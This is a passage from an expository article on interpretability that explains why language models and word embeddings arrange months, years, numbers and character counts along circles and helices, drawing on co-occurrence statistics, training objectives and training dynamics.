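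log( *P*(both words) / (*P*(first word) × *P*(second word)) )

The score for a pair of words is zero if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. Earlier work showed that the learned vectors consist of the top eigenvectors of the matrix of these scores, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's magnitude, so the shape follows from the eigenvectors.

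A cycle of four seasons, with invented scores, is small enough to work out by hand.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.9, 0, −0.9, 0), which is 0.9 times the original vector. The matrix also scales (0, 1, 0, −1) by 0.9, so both vectors are eigenvectors. Their entries are the cosines and sines, respectively, of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Using the first vector for x-coordinates and the second for y-coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). These points lie on a circle in seasonal order.

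The matrix has two other eigenvectors. One is constant, with an eigenvalue of 1.9, and disappears when researchers subtract the average before plotting. The other is (1, −1, 1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0.3. It moves the seasons alternately up and down by a smaller amount, so the ring ripples in a third dimension. Modell and colleagues saw similar bends when they plotted Mistral 7B's weekdays and months in three dimensions.

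The same calculation works for twelve months. Let *C*(*g*) be the score for two months that are *g* months apart. Multiplying the matrix by a cosine wave gives, for month *j*,

Σ *C*(*g*) cos(30°(*j* + *g*)) = cos(30°*j*) Σ *C*(*g*) cos(30°*g*) − sin(30°*j*) Σ *C*(*g*) sin(30°*g*)

The last sum is zero, because gaps of the same size forwards and backwards have equal scores but opposite sines. This leaves the original cosine wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave is an eigenvector for the same reason, as are waves that complete two or more cycles in a year. The argument requires only that the score depend on the gap and not on the particular months, which Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry.

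They found that the scores for months fall off roughly exponentially with the gap. If the whole cycle has length 2 and the scores fade over a distance σ, the wave with *n* cycles has an amplitude proportional to

√( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²*n*²) )

The slowest waves are the largest, so a plot of the top two components shows a plain circle. The ripples appear only in further dimensions.

### Years, which don't wrap around

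A sequence of years has ends. If it runs from 1700 to 2020, the year 1700 has neighbours on only one side, so its row in the matrix is not a shifted copy of the row for 1850. Karkada and colleagues prove that when scores fade exponentially, the eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. If the scores fade over half the length of the sequence, for example, the slowest wave completes about 0.65 of a cycle and the next about 1.05. Plotted against each other, these two waves form an open arch instead of a closed ring.

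The slowest wave rises over most of the sequence, so it can look like the straight axis of a helix. This might partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B represents character counts on a helix-like curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* describes one component of that curve that rises almost steadily with the count and two that rotate.

The waves also explain why linear probes can read dates accurately even though the model has no single direction for time. A probe takes a weighted sum of the sine waves, which can approximate a straight line, and each additional wave improves the approximation.

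Karkada and colleagues tested these predictions on word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and on Gemma 2 2B. Both had a ring of months and an open curve of years with the predicted pattern of waves. In the word embeddings, "May" is out of place on the ring because it is also a verb. Gemma can use context to distinguish the two meanings, and its ring becomes rounder in later layers. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers them so heavily.

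The proofs apply only to word embeddings. The match with Gemma suggests that language models inherit the same geometry, but doesn't show how their training produces it.

### A circle without any pairs of months

The ring does not come only from months that appear together. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence score for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, trained on a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still arranged the months in a circle in the right order.

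Other words still carry the information. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving every seasonal word its own peak time of year. In their model, the eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 scores between months hardly affects those eigenvalues.

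This makes the statistical explanation much harder to dismiss. A circle of months can form simply because the use of many words depends on the time of year, even without sentences that list the months in order or do arithmetic with them.

### Distance along the curve

Similarity between vectors can also determine how the values are spaced along a curve. Modell and colleagues assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two vectors is a smooth function *g* of *d*², the squared distance between the values they represent. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between the vectors is

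2 − 2*g*(*d*²) ≈ −2*g*′(0) *d*²

The approximation holds for small *d* because identical values have a similarity of 1. Each small step of size *d* therefore has length √(−2*g*′(0)) × *d* on the curve. These lengths add up, so distance along the curve is proportional to distance between the values, however much the curve bends.

In an OpenAI text-embedding model, distances along the curve for the days of the year had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues got a correlation of 0.99 by measuring each year as log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910.

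The researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the high correlation is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The need for a logarithmic scale also shows the limits of translation symmetry, because ten years is not the same distance everywhere on GPT-2's curve. Similarly, in Haiku, a difference of ten characters matters less at the end of a long line, where the features cover wider ranges. The wave theory explains the bends in such curves better than it explains their uneven spacing.

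### Interference that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that overlap between features can be useful when the features tend to occur together, although the usual account of superposition treats overlap as noise that a model should avoid. They trained a small network to compress and then rebuild lists of the words present in Wikipedia passages. The lists recorded which of 10,000 words appeared in a passage, but not their order.

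The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near "December". When both words are present, the overlap with "December" helps the network rebuild "Christmas". When all the months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel, so the network doesn't add the word by mistake.

Prieto and colleagues also trained networks on twelve artificial features that were correlated in a cycle, and found that the features' arrangement depended on how many dimensions the network had. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve they were all perpendicular. A penalty on large weights, which is common in language-model training, also favoured arrangements that reflect the correlations, because they need smaller weights.

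In these networks, the circle therefore depends on both a shortage of dimensions and the statistics of the text, but Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts a circle even when there are as many dimensions as words. The results differ because the training goals differ. Prieto and colleagues' network is trained to reconstruct each word, which is easiest when the word vectors are all perpendicular. A word-embedding model is trained to reproduce how often words appear together, and perpendicular vectors would lose that information.

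Some circles can't come from correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on remainder addition in which each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no number occurred more often with some numbers than with others. The network still learned circles. Another network, trained to give the compass direction from one American city to another, learned a map of the country. When the researchers kept only the dimensions that encoded the circles or the map and removed the rest, over 90% of the total, the networks were still right 94% and 93% of the time, respectively. When they removed only the dimensions that encoded the circles or the map, accuracy fell to 3% and 22%.

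Prieto and colleagues call such coordinates "value-coding", because the network's calculation requires the values themselves. They suggest checking whether a shape mirrors the correlations in the data. If it does, those correlations may fully explain it. This check works well in small networks with controlled data but is less decisive in a language model, where months are correlated in text and also appear in calendar questions.

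### Waves in numbers that a probe can't use

The periods of 2, 5 and 10 in number vectors are also weak evidence on their own. *Convergent Evolution* found them in the starting vectors of transformers and other kinds of language model, and in simple word embeddings. Even a list of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in text has peaks at these periods, presumably because people favour round numbers. Kadlčík and colleagues found little sign of waves in OLMo 2 32B, so the pattern may not be universal.

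A Fourier peak at period 10 means that the average vectors for the ten last digits differ. A linear probe may still be unable to tell which last digit a particular number has, because the vectors for numbers with the same last digit may be widely scattered. The paper proves that the probe needs some Fourier strength at that period to succeed, but that no amount of it guarantees success.

A one-dimensional example makes the difference clear. Place each number at

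*e*(*n*) = 5 × (last digit of *n*) + *B* × (*n* ÷ 10, rounded down)

If *B* is 0.03, the numbers below 1,000 that end in 3 lie between 15 and 18, and those that end in 4 lie between 20 and 23, so a probe can separate them almost perfectly. If *B* is 31, the numbers ending in 3 lie at 15, 46, 77 and so on, mixed in with the others, and the best linear probe is barely more accurate than guessing. The Fourier strength at period 10 is the same in both cases, because changing *B* moves the averages for all ten digits by the same amount.

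To find out when models develop separable classes, the researchers trained models of about 300 million weights on ten billion tokens of web text. They scored probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy. The table gives κ for the last digit in transformers with restricted training data or context. Every version had nearly the same Fourier peaks.

| What the transformer could learn from | κ for the last digit |
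|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85 |
| Up to 8 numbers visible at once | 77 |
| Only 64 tokens visible at once | 72 |
| Only one number visible at once | 45 |
| Only 2 tokens visible at once | 41 |
| Numbers swapped with those from other texts | 29 |
| Numbers replaced at random, with the same frequencies | About 0 |

The peaks depend only on how often each number appears, while the separable classes depend on information about where numbers appear. Both the surrounding words and other nearby numbers help. When the researchers later trained the models on addition, the one previously trained on ordinary text learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers.

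The model's design also mattered. Two recent alternatives to the transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored between 70 and 80. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, had higher peaks than the transformer but a κ near 0. Adding connections that carry each layer's input past the layer, like those that form a transformer's residual stream, raised the LSTM's κ to 39. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, also had an effect. The transformer scored 85 with Muon and 72 with the more common AdamW, while Mamba-2 scored slightly higher with AdamW.

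Training on arithmetic alone gave a different result, which depended on the tokenizer. The researchers used one token for each block of three digits. In sums of numbers with up to nine digits, the model has to add blocks, keep the remainder after division by 1,000 and pass any carry to the next block. Models trained on these sums developed nearly perfect classes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which all divide 1,000. When sums fit into a single token, the model doesn't need to take a remainder. In models trained on those sums, the peaks varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance.

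The number base also changed the periods. Models trained in base 15 developed classes for 3, 5 and 15, while those trained in base 16 developed none. This may be because 16, unlike 10 and 15, isn't a product of two smaller numbers with no common factor.

These experiments show that the periods of the number helix come from human notation as it appears in text and tokens, but they cover only the starting vectors.

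### When the character count begins to matter

Watching a model during training can show whether a shape forms before the ability that seems to depend on it. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026), Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text with one fixed line width. The curve representing character count emerged fairly suddenly, at the same time as the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

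Chaudhari also deleted the subspace for the character count at different stages of training. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve approached its final form, the deletion increasingly harmed the predictions, especially of line breaks. The curve therefore became more useful as it formed, as one would expect if the task drove its formation.

The weights changed in a way known as escape from a saddle. A saddle is a point where the error is nearly flat in most directions but falls away in a few. Training slows down near it until the weights move in one of those few directions. Chaudhari observed a temporary downward-curving direction of this kind, and the attention weights changed in only a few dimensions. Starting with smaller weights delayed the transition.

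The number classes in *Convergent Evolution* developed differently, with the Fourier peaks and the probes' accuracy both rising smoothly during training on text. This contrast fits the idea that general statistics shape the number vectors, while a specific task shapes the count. But the models and data differ too much for a reliable comparison. Chaudhari's task is also simpler than Haiku's, because it has a single line width and the model never has to compare the count with a changing limit.

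### Matching the explanations to the shapes

Text statistics are the best explanation for why months form a ring. The ring appears in word embeddings, which have no layers to calculate with, and in GPT-2, which can't do calendar arithmetic. The same explanation should apply to weekdays, but Karkada and colleagues tested only months, years and places.

Unlike numbers and dates, the character count isn't a word in the text, so it has no row in a table of word pairs and the model has to calculate it from the lengths of tokens. The count is useful for predicting fixed-width text, and its curve ripples because the model has few dimensions in which to represent it. Deletion experiments in Haiku and in Chaudhari's small transformer both link the count to line breaking.

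Text statistics explain only part of how language models represent integers. The frequencies of numbers in text are enough to produce Fourier peaks, and the contexts in which numbers appear are enough to make their last digits separable. Neither result requires the model to add, so a helix in the starting vectors for numbers isn't evidence that the model uses the Clock algorithm. But GPT-J has to produce the helix for a sum from two other numbers, so that helix can't come from the statistics of single tokens.

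If text statistics alone can produce a shape, finding that shape in a model is not evidence of an algorithm. For example, a list of number frequencies has peaks at 2, 5 and 10 even though it performs no computation. But a model can still use such a shape, as Llama 3 8B does when it identifies the starting month from a position on the ring.
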